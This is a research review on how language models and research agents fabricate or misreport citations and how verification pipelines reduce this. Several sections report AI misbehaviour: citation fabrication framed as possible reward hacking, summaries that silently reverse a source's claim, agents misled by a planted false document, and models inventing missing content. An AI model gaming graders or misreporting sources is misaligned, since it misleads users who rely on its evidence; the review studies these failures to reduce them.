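A model that replaces a dead link with a working one is choosing a source after writing the claim, and the new page may not contain that claim. In *sciwrite-lint*, Samsonau (2026) calls looking up a reference "necessary but insufficient". His program also compares authors and titles with catalogue records and checks whether two identifiers in one reference belong to different papers. A language model then reads the relevant sections of the cited paper to judge whether they support the claim.

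The program found 98.5% of the errors inserted into papers for Samsonau's evaluation, although inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make naturally. It also looks up retractions, which a model judging whether a source supports a claim would usually miss, because a retracted paper can still support the claim.

### Searching for evidence after writing

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an early system that researches and corrects a finished draft. A language model writes questions about the draft's claims, and a search engine finds pages for each question. The system keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. The model then decides whether the draft and the passage imply the same answer to the question, and if they don't, it edits the draft as little as possible. One draft said that an Indian pay commission submitted its report in 2016. RARR found a page that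 gave November 2015 and changed only the year.

Human raters judged whether the retrieved evidence fully supported each sentence. After RARR's edits, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 35% to 43% for factual answers, from 25% to 32% for chains of reasoning, and from 13% to 28% for conversational replies. RARR preserved the intent of at least 90% of the passages. EFEC, another editing system, reached 48% support on factual answers but preserved the intent of only 16% of them. It often cut a whole passage down to one sentence, which makes it easier to raise the share of supported sentences.

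More than half the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. One reason is that RARR tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence. It also introduced errors. For example, it found a page inviting people to watch an old crime drama on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed the drama's original broadcaster from NBC to MeTV.

The way a checker searches can bias what it finds. Gao, Dai and colleagues checked a draft sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches. When they used the sentence itself as the search query, they found an article that supported it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. A checker that looks for support is therefore likely to find some, even for a false claim. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a later system of this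 kind.

### Why a self-check should not see the draft

A model can also check a draft without searching. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, plan questions about its facts, answer them from memory and then revise. In their example, a model includes Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York, but answers Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

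Answering the checking questions separately from the draft matters because a model that can still see its draft is more likely to repeat the mistakes in it, such as the claim that Clinton was born in New York. The researchers tested this with Llama 65B by changing what the model could see while it answered.

| What the model saw when answering | Correct names in lists | Supported facts in biographies | Facts per biography |
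|---|---|---|---|
| No checking questions | 17% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| The draft and all the questions | 29% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| All the questions, without the draft | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One question at a time, without the draft | 32% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison with the draft | Not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped in both tasks. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which repeated the suspect fact and made the model more likely to agree with it.

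Checking also removed some correct material. With the best method, supported facts per biography fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 (the product of the last two columns), while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. That is a good tradeoff for biographies. For the lists, the average number of correct names fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The experiment also suggests that the model often had the right information but failed to use it while writing a list. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. These percentages measure different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how often this happened.

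The method is weak because the model has only its memory to check against. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that it may therefore approve wrong answers, especially in specialized fields. A research agent's self-check can also wrongly pass a fact that is true but that the agent remembered rather than found in anything it read. Letting the model search before it revises helps with both problems. OpenScholar, a system that writes literature reviews, combines self-criticism with further searching in this way.

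### Filtering claims before the final rewrite

*VeriCite*, by Qian, Fan and colleagues, checks statements partway through writing. The model first drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. A separate model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, then compares each statement with the passages it cites, and the system discards those the passages don't support.

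Next, the writing model selects the useful passages and answers the question again from each one alone. The checker tests these statements too, and code attaches the passage's number to those that pass. Finally, the writing model combines the remaining statements, removes repetition and merges the citations. It is instructed not to change the statements' meaning.

The table compares VeriCite with ordinary cited answers, averaged over four question sets.

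| Model | Citation F1, ordinary | Citation F1, VeriCite | Correctness, ordinary | Correctness, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Citations improved by 6 to 12 points, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions that required an explanation, correctness fell by one to two points for all five models.

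In an ablation on ambiguous factual questions, removing the check lowered Llama 3 8B's citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9, a larger drop than removing either the draft or the evidence selection. Correctness stayed at 41.6. The check evidently made the citations more reliable without making the answers more correct, perhaps because many of the statements it discarded were correct but unsupported, or irrelevant to the question.

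VeriCite doesn't check the text again after the final rewrite. Every statement that entered the rewrite had passed verification, yet citation recall in the finished answers was 81%, so about a fifth of the sentences lacked full support from their citations. The rewriting model may have merged statements badly, dropped citations or added material from the passages, which it could still see. Checking the final text would catch some of these errors.

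### Do the writer and the checker make the same mistakes?

A model that misreads a passage while writing may misread it the same way while checking. Qian and colleagues tested three checkers on 200 questions, using Llama 3 8B to write the answers each time. Citation F1 was 80.1 with a specialist checker, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama checked its own work.

This fits the idea of shared errors, but Llama 3 8B may be poor at checking any model's answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have Llama check another model's answers and have another general model of similar ability check Llama's. If Llama were much worse at finding its own errors than another model's, that would be strong evidence of shared errors.

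The checker can also share errors with the program that scores the results. ALCE's citation measures, which are standard for this kind of experiment, rely on the same kind of model as VeriCite's specialist checker. If both models wrongly accept a claim, it passes the check and counts as supported. Some of VeriCite's gain, and some of the specialist's narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1, could come from these shared errors.

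A model that confuses two percentages while writing may confuse them again while checking, but a text search won't. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a system that combines results from several studies, uses a validation agent to look for each extracted statistic in the original article. The agent corrects misplaced values and removes those it can't find. This should remove the invented 40% from the report on nurses, but if the agent looked only for the number, the real 18% could still pass in a sentence about blood pressure levels.

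### Telling an agent to verify

The simplest option is to ask the agent to check its own evidence as it works. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested three such instructions with GPT-5.4. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent could work out the answer by combining records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates. The researchers then added one document that stated a false answer outright. In one task, the records showed that Brindle Components was the only supplier with a current certificate and three on-time deliveries, but a short trade review named Orison Fabrication.

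GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false document. The table shows the results after the researchers added the document. The last column covers only those 81 tasks.

| Instruction | Correct answers | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 100 | 84.0% |
| Generic: make sure the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching | 28 of 100 | 69.1% |
| Specific: check any answer stated in a summary against the underlying records | 67 of 100 | 19.8% |
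| Enforced: retrieve and cite at least two records before answering | 64 of 100 | 21.0% |

The generic instruction probably helped so little because the false document did support the false answer. An agent could follow the instruction, confirm that the trade review named Orison, and stop. The specific and enforced instructions worked much better, but both included a warning about summaries, which were the trap the researchers had set. An agent on the open web would rarely get such a precise warning. Making the check compulsory brought no extra benefit over advising it, and the three-task difference could easily be chance.

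"Enforced" also meant only stronger wording. No code stopped the agent from answering before it had cited two records.

The agent had read these false answers in a document, so they are not fabrications. A check that only compares each answer with its cited document would pass all of them. To catch them, the checker must also read documents that the answer doesn't cite.

With the false document present, the agent retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered 91 tasks correctly despite the false document. Stopping the search too soon therefore seems to explain many of the failures, but not all. In two of the three transcripts the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had returned records that refuted it.

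### What gets through

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and a checker catches 70% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | In the draft | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Sound claims | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| All claims | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The checker lowers the share of unsupported claims from 20% to 7.7% (6 of the 78 that remain). It also rejects eight sound claims, more than a third of its rejections. Reviewing the rejected claims again would save some of the sound ones.

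The same calculation works for any checker. If *u* is the share of claims that are unsupported at the start, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *r* the share of sound claims that it wrongly rejects, then:

> unsupported share after checking = *u*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)]

As drafts improve, a larger share of the checker's rejections are wrong. If only five of the 100 claims were unsupported, the same checker would on average catch 3.5 of them and reject 9.5 supported ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

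A second check helps less when it shares the first one's errors. If another checker had the same success rates but made its mistakes independently, it would catch 70% of the six remaining unsupported claims, leaving 1.8 unsupported claims among the 66.6 that remain, or 2.7%. If it missed the same unsupported claims as the first, it would catch none of the six. Running the same model twice would probably give a result between these two.

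A checker can also change which errors seem most common. Suppose that ten of the 20 unsupported claims were inventions and ten were overstatements, which judge models often miss. A checker that caught nine inventions and five overstatements would have caught 70% of the errors, and five of the remaining six would be overstatements. Anyone who examined only the finished report might conclude that the writer rarely invents claims, even though half of its original errors were inventions.

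### What a gain from checking says about the cause

A large fall in errors after checking shows that the checker could recognize many of them from the evidence it had, but not how they got into the draft. If the draft gave a wrong figure of 40%, the checker would catch it by reading the source page, whether the model had remembered the figure from training or taken it from a garbled note. Checking could remove every error of both kinds without revealing which was more common.

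If a model gets a fact wrong in a draft but answers correctly when asked about it separately in a verification pass, missing knowledge doesn't explain the error. The error could still have come from the wording already in the draft, the pressure to fill a list, or a random choice of token.

The *DRNOISE* instructions give better evidence about causes than a check on a finished draft does, because they changed how the agent searched before it answered. Their success suggests that GPT-5.4 could have solved many of the tasks if it had kept searching and trusted the summary less. But the specific instruction encouraged both, so its effect can't show which mattered more.

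A verification pass could reveal more if it recorded the claims it rejected. In a multi-agent system, the checker could compare each rejected claim with the notes the writer received. A claim that agreed with the notes would suggest that evidence was lost between steps. If a claim didn't agree with them, researchers could rerun the writing step without the notes to see whether the model produced the same claim from memory.

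## Can the demand for citations itself cause fabrication?

A model with no source for a claim can leave the claim uncited, say that it found nothing, or invent a source. Training or a prompt that favors inventing a source could cause fabrication even in a model that can recognize it has none. Experiments show that asking for citations can make models fabricate more of them, but they don't show that rewards during training are the reason.

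### Two explanations

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it then learns from comparisons in which a person or another model chose the better of two answers. If these graders favor answers with citations but seldom look the citations up, an invented citation helps an answer as much as a real one. Inventing citations would then be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure was meant to capture.

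The rival explanation is that models fabricate only where their knowledge or retrieval fails. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that fits this view. In one study, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and the more capable GPT-4 invented 18%. In another, GPT-3.5 was less reliable on more specialized prompts.

When a question has a well-known source, both explanations predict little fabrication, because the model can earn the same credit by giving the real citation. When no true source exists, the knowledge explanation predicts about as much fabrication as when a real source is too obscure for the model to recall. The reward explanation predicts that the rate also depends on what the prompt asks for and allows. Both explanations could be partly right, since the model may not know of a source and pressure may affect what it writes instead.

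### Do graders reward unchecked citations?

The evidence on graders is mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users voted on answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations raised an answer's rating almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, favored supporting citations and penalized irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations. Model judges had stronger preferences than people about some aspects of citations, even though the models could not see the sources.

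Naboulsi built a deliberately naive grader that scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, without checking whether the sources existed. In 3,600 pairs of answers, it favored the post-trained model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The grader was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked. This shows that a simple grader could encourage fabrication, but not that any developer used one like it.

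### The same questions before and after post-training

Naboulsi's main experiments used 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no true source. He tested twelve versions of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B): the base version of each and three stages of its post-training. None of the models could search.

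Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model to say so if it was not certain a source existed. The last, the length-matched control, asked for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources.

The models produced 40,840 citations. A search of scholarly and legal databases classed 42.9% as fabricated and could not verify another 35.4%, but in a manually checked sample these labels were right only 46% of the time. Naboulsi therefore had a judge model search the web for the doubtful citations and for many that the first search had classed as real. Its corrected results, added up across the three subjects, come to about 51% real, 45% fabricated and 4% unverifiable. In a second manual check, 12 of the 60 citations that the judge had labelled fabricated were not, so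 the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Naboulsi registered his hypotheses publicly before running the models, so he could not choose them to fit the results.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most for obscure real sources. | Not supported |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models. | Supported |
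| The same is true of closed commercial models. | Not tested |
| Fabrication is detectable in the internal activity of a 70B model. | Not tested at that size; supported in an 8B model |
| A naive grader prefers post-trained answers. | Supported, mainly because they contain more citations |

The second hypothesis had the clearest result. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

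| Models | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking post-trained models for a longer answer raised their fabrication rate only to about 45%, so length explains a minority of the increase. Part of the rest arises because the models cited more, which gave each answer more chances to include a false citation. Naboulsi later added three models and adjusted for the number of citations. The odds ratio comparing the effect of the request for citations on post-trained and base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference.

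The base models seldom cited anything, so their low fabrication rates don't show that they were careful. The base version of OLMo 2 cited something in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, which was added later, did cite often, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. With all fifteen models included, the overall difference between base and post-trained models was still large (41.5 points).

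By contrast, in an earlier pilot with Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, asking for a longer answer raised fabrication slightly more than asking for citations did. The effect of asking for citations may therefore not carry over to other commercial models.

The first hypothesis failed. For obscure sources, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training, but it rose about as steeply for well-known sources. Naboulsi had run only 12 of the 23 models he had planned, giving him a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization, so graders' preferences can't be the whole explanation. A model could still learn the same habit by imitating examples full of citations.

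The results for each kind of question are also informative. These rates combine base and post-trained models.

| Kind of question | Question alone | Citations requested | Longer answer requested | Told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure source | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| No true source | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

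When the prompt contained only the question, fabrication rose as sources became harder to find, consistent with the knowledge explanation. But asking for citations increased fabrication most, by 29 points, on questions with a well-known source. One possible reason is that the prompt required two citations and the models had learned only one. On questions with no true source, asking for a longer answer caused more fabrication than asking for citations, so other demands can also cause fabrication.

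For the fourth hypothesis, Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of an 8B model to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones. It scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's internal activity therefore differs when it fabricates a citation, but this doesn't show that the model recognizes the citation as false.

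Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Post-trained models may just be better at following instructions. A model that obeys a request for sources without being able to check them will invent some, regardless of what graders rewarded during training. Separating the two explanations would require training copies of a model with different rewards for citations.

### When a prompt asks for sources the model can't recall

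In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) varied the kind of citations they requested. They gave four models 144 questions under five prompts, again without retrieval. The table shows the share of citations that their code classed as fabricated.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five citations | 15.7% | 28.1% | 36.9% | 44.2% |
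| Five, from a given range of years | 34.7% | 45.1% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| Eight, in a survey of approaches | 16.1% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| Five, without claiming access to memorized documents | 16.5% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| All three constraints, eight citations | 35.9% | 45.2% | 38.6% | 50.7% |

These rates are probably too low. The code could not classify another 36% to 61% of the citations in each test, and 16 of the 35 unclassified citations that the researchers checked by hand were fabricated.

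The date restriction did the most harm to the two commercial models. All the ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, so they required recent papers, which the models were least likely to know. GPT-4o's share of citations confirmed as real fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. It still supplied five citations per answer, and only 0.1% fell outside the dates, so a check of format and dates would have found almost nothing wrong. Some references paired a real journal with an article it never published, while others combined surnames from the right field into a list of authors who had never written together.

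Asking for more citations did not always raise the share that were fabricated. When the prompt changed from requesting five citations to requesting a survey with eight, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, and its fabricated share hardly changed. The average number of fabricated citations per answer still rose, from about 0.8 to 1.3. Qwen, which seems to have had fewer relevant papers to draw on, did worse on both measures.

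These results fit a combination of the two explanations, in which models fabricate when a prompt requires more sources than they can recall. The results can't show what the demand itself contributes, because every prompt included a request for citations.

### Changing what a source says

Pressure from training can also affect how a model reports a document it has been given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which models would normally accept in one version and reject in the other. For example, if a document stated that a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5, an unfaithful summary might state that the study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4.

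Every model was less faithful to the claims it would normally reject. For Tülu 3 70B, a post-trained version of Llama, this gap in faithfulness was 4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 31 points after preference optimization. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of its summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6% to 47%.

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from fabrication because the model suppresses or changes something that is present. But a summary that reverses a document's finding also attributes to the document a finding it doesn't contain. The cause isn't pressure to look sourced, since the model already has a source and departs from it because of the source's content.

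The researchers also changed the preference training, which Naboulsi could not do. When they rewarded faithful summaries of the rejected claims, the gap for an 8B model was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points under standard training. However, the gap was only about six points before any preference training. The new version used just 1,119 pairs of answers, so some of the improvement may come from training the model less.

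In one test directly relevant to quote-first methods, the prompt asked for a document's main conclusion exactly as stated. The gap was 12 points or less for the open models but 45 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failures included refusals and added commentary as well as altered quotations. A check for verbatim matches would reject an altered quotation, but if the model then left the passage out, the report would lose evidence against the model's existing beliefs.

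### Removing the evidence

If a model invents evidence because it has no acceptable way to report a gap, giving it one should help. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) asked a model to list pieces of evidence where there were none. The model listed 7.4 items on average when the prompt asked for one to ten, and still listed 5.3 when the prompt allowed zero to ten. When the prompt also included an explicit option to abstain, the model listed nothing in 49 of 50 runs with the one-to-ten range and in all 50 with the zero-to-ten range. The option to report nothing evidently has to be explicit. The placeholders that Jha and colleagues offered served the same purpose.

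In *PhantomFill* (2026), an option to abstain helped only the models that least needed it. The study gave models records with crucial content missing, such as a customer support ticket without the call transcript. When the output format had required fields and no way to report missing evidence, GPT-5.5 and all nine open models invented content every time. A direct ban worked better in ordinary text, where an instruction not to infer anyone's feelings reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%.

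Naboulsi's instruction to admit uncertainty also reduced the share of answers with a fabricated citation, from 55% to 14% on questions with no true source. Much of the improvement came from citing less, as the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all questions. Among answers that still cited something, the share with a fabrication fell from about half to about a third.

Few recent models decline without such help. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, and only two models declined a substantial share of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate but answered only about half the time. That rate covers all responses, including refusals, so the rate among its actual answers would be about twice as high.

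### What a compulsory quotation may do

A quote-first system that always requires a quotation could create the same problem as a form with required fields. Suppose a user asks whether night shifts cause diabetes, and the agent has retrieved only the study of nurses' blood pressure. If the agent must provide a quotation, it can invent one about diabetes or copy an irrelevant sentence about blood pressure. Checking for a verbatim match would catch the invented quotation, but if the system keeps asking until a quotation passes, it may push the model toward the irrelevant sentence. Allowing "no supporting passage found" as an entry avoids this, provided the system doesn't treat it as an error and try again.

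The experiments on missing evidence asked for lists and completed forms, not exact quotations from retrieved pages, so they did not test this arrangement. The clinical study of compulsory quotations let models say that the guidelines contained no answer, but all its questions came from sections that contained one. A direct test would remove the relevant passages for half the questions, then compare optional with compulsory quotations, each with and without an explicit way to report that the answer is missing. Researchers would need to count irrelevant quotations as well as invented ones.

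Asking for citations may also have a smaller effect in research agents than in Naboulsi's experiments, because an agent that has retrieved real pages can cite those instead of inventing a source. It might still cite a real but irrelevant page. Naboulsi's results can't show how often this would happen, because his judge checked whether the cited works existed, not whether they supported the claims. Running his four prompts with retrieval, and checking support as well as existence, would show whether asking for citations causes either problem in research agents.

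## How accurate are the citations of literature-synthesis agents that gather evidence first?

Literature-synthesis agents answer scientific questions using published papers. Their citation scores range from about 25 to 100 out of 100, largely because researchers have measured different things. The better-controlled comparisons suggest that choosing good evidence before writing improves citations a great deal. But a recent test on articles about a weather pattern found that an agent can quote a paper exactly and still misjudge how much information the paper contains on the subject, an error that none of these scores measures.

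### Three routes from papers to prose

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. *Nature* has since accepted the work, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI, which helped build the system. A reranker, a small model that reads the question and a passage together, scores each candidate passage. For questions that need several papers, the writing model receives the ten best passages.

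The model drafts an answer that cites the passages by number. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a request for results from other kinds of task, and revises the draft to address each one, searching again when needed. Finally, it looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and cites a passage that supports each of them. OpenScholar therefore selects its evidence first but adds some of its citations after it has written the claims.

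PaperQA2, from the research organization FutureHouse, adds a summarizing step between the source and the writing model. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe the agent in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. It searches for papers by keyword, follows citations from one paper to another, and ranks chunks of text by their similarity to the question. A language model then reads each of the top 30 chunks, scores its relevance and summarizes what it contributes to the answer. The writing model receives only the best summaries.

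The third system is the closest to quote-first generation. In *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the retrieved passages from one paper at a time, along with the paper's abstract, and copies out quotations that help to answer the question. The system drops any paper with nothing relevant. The model then plans the sections of a report and assigns quotations to each. It writes the sections in order, using each section's quotations and the abstracts of any papers they cite. Singh and colleagues prompt the model to copy the exact wording, but they do not describe a check for verbatim matches.

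The table shows what each writing model might receive from the invented page about night-shift nurses.

| System | What the writer receives |
|---|---|
| OpenScholar | A 250-word passage that contains the sentence about high blood pressure |
| PaperQA2 | A summary: "Nurses on night shifts reported high blood pressure more often (18%)." |
| Scholar QA | The exact sentence, assigned to a section on blood pressure |

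PaperQA2 is the most likely to lose evidence between steps, because its writer works from summaries, and a summary can drop the comparison with day shifts. Scholar QA gives its writer exact quotes, but these may leave out a qualification elsewhere on the page.

### OpenScholar and the value of good passages

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar with expert-written questions. They scored citations automatically with measures adapted from ALCE, counting only statements that need a citation. The table gives citation F1 on four question sets.

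| System | Computer science | Several fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o given retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
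| PaperQA2 with GPT-4o | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

GPT-4o's scores without retrieval are near zero because 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% of those in biomedicine did not exist. The paper's abstract gives a range of 78% to 90%, which understates the biomedicine figure. OpenScholar's 8B model cited no invented papers.

OpenScholar gave better answers than PaperQA2 on the computer science questions, but when both systems used GPT-4o, PaperQA2 scored 5 to 13 points higher for citations on every question set. Summarizing each passage before writing may have helped PaperQA2, although the two systems also search differently.

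An ablation on the computer science questions shows which parts of OpenScholar matter most for citations.

| Part removed | Citation F1, 8B model | Citation F1, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| Reranking | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Comments and revision | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| Final citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |
| Special training | 42.3 | Not applicable |

Removing the reranker did far more damage than removing the final check. With the 8B model, it lowered citation F1 by almost 20 points but the answer score by less than two. When the passages are poor, the model may still write much the same answer from memory and then have little to cite for it. The answer score may also be too coarse to reflect the loss, because 40% of it depends on general qualities such as length and expertise.

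Asai and colleagues also asked 16 experts to compare OpenScholar's answers with answers written by other experts. The 16 experts preferred the 8B version's answers 51% of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70% of the time. These preferences are not evidence of accurate citation, since the experts may have weighed the quality of the writing more than whether the sources supported the claims.

### PaperQA2 against Wikipedia

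Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 articles about human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts then graded 375 statements sampled from the two sets of articles and checked their citations, without knowing which set each statement came from.

| Result | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
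| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, among cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The researchers then examined the statements in the second row. Of PaperQA2's 23, they attributed 12 to faulty reasoning, which includes claiming more than the source supports, and 10 to a missing or overly broad citation. They judged the last one trivial. Wikipedia had 26 reasoning errors and 16 citation errors. Of all PaperQA2's statements, about 7% therefore had a problem with the content itself, compared with 15% of Wikipedia's.

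The evidence for PaperQA2's summarizing step comes from a different test, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Removing the step significantly lowered the number of correct answers, but using a weaker model for it, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B, was worse than having no summaries. This fits the finding that AI-Q's orchestrator did slightly better without its researchers' notes. The PaperQA2 ablation measured answers, so it doesn't show how much the summaries improved the citations.

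### Scholar QA and the limits of its quotations

Singh and colleagues compared Scholar QA with other systems on the 100 computer science questions that Asai and colleagues used. GPT-4o judged the citations, and every sentence in a report counted as a claim.

| System | Citation score | Score for required content |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.1 | 58.0 |
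| STORM | 40.2 | 54.2 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 25.9 | 49.3 |
| PaperQA2 | 25.3 | 38.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 25.2 | 38.7 |

Scholar QA scored about twice as high for citations as OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Its quotation step may be part of the reason, but it also used different models, and Singh and colleagues did not test a version without that step. The newer Claude model covered more of the required content but had a lower citation score.

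An early version of Scholar QA could write only from its quotations. When the retrieved passages were not relevant enough, it discussed whatever the quotations contained and failed to answer the question. More than 30% of the test questions also called for background information that the question itself might not require. Singh and colleagues therefore let the model write from memory when it lacked passages, as long as it labeled the text "LLM Memory". Like the placeholders in *Paper Pilot*, this lets the model fill a gap honestly. As a result, Scholar QA's reports are not based wholly on quotations, and the sentences from memory probably lower its citation score.

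Incorrect or missing references were the second most common subject, after requests for more detail, in the 383 neutral or negative user comments that Singh and colleagues read. One user complained that the first source cited was about dietary cholesterol in rabbits, not rats.

### Two systems from 2026

*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) extracts its evidence before anyone asks a question. It uses language models to divide 147,000 chemistry papers into 2.4 million claims, and stores each claim with a quotation and the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves claims instead of papers.

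To test AskChem, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer 30 questions that each required several papers, and looked up every cited DOI in the Crossref registry. The share of DOIs that existed rose from 88.3% without retrieval to 100% with AskChem, and the average number of verified DOIs per answer rose from 9.6 to 18.1. For one question about catalysts for converting carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 alone cited 14 DOIs, six of which did not exist, while with AskChem it cited 22 real ones.

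Other systems with retrieval also did well on this measure. Paperclip, a search tool for scientific papers, scored 100%; a PaperQA-family agent from Edison Scientific scored 99.1%; and Google's NotebookLM scored 93.7%. A model that cites only papers it has retrieved would be expected to score 100%. Yan and colleagues note that their checks make claims traceable but don't prove that the system interpreted each source correctly. On a more demanding measure, whether the cited papers were on topic, the score rose from 65.8% to 86.6% with AskChem, slightly below Edison's 89.7%.

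SciLENS has the best citation score of the systems in its own study, and its results are more informative about training. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same search tools and database of 12 million paper records. They trained their own agent from Qwen3-30B-A3B, first by having it imitate about 20,000 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, then by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, early planning and use of evidence. The table gives some of the results on computer science questions.

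| Model | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before training | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| SciLENS after the first stage | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| SciLENS after both stages | 74.0 | 76.8 |
| DR Tulu | 51.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 60.8 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 50.3 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.9 | 32.9 |

GPT-5.2's answers were almost as good as SciLENS's, but its citations were far worse. Both had the same evidence available, so access to good papers was not enough for good citations. The two small models with the highest citation scores, SciLENS and DR Tulu, had both been trained on examples of research with search tools. Part of the improvement in SciLENS came from learning to use the tools, because the untrained model often failed to read their output.

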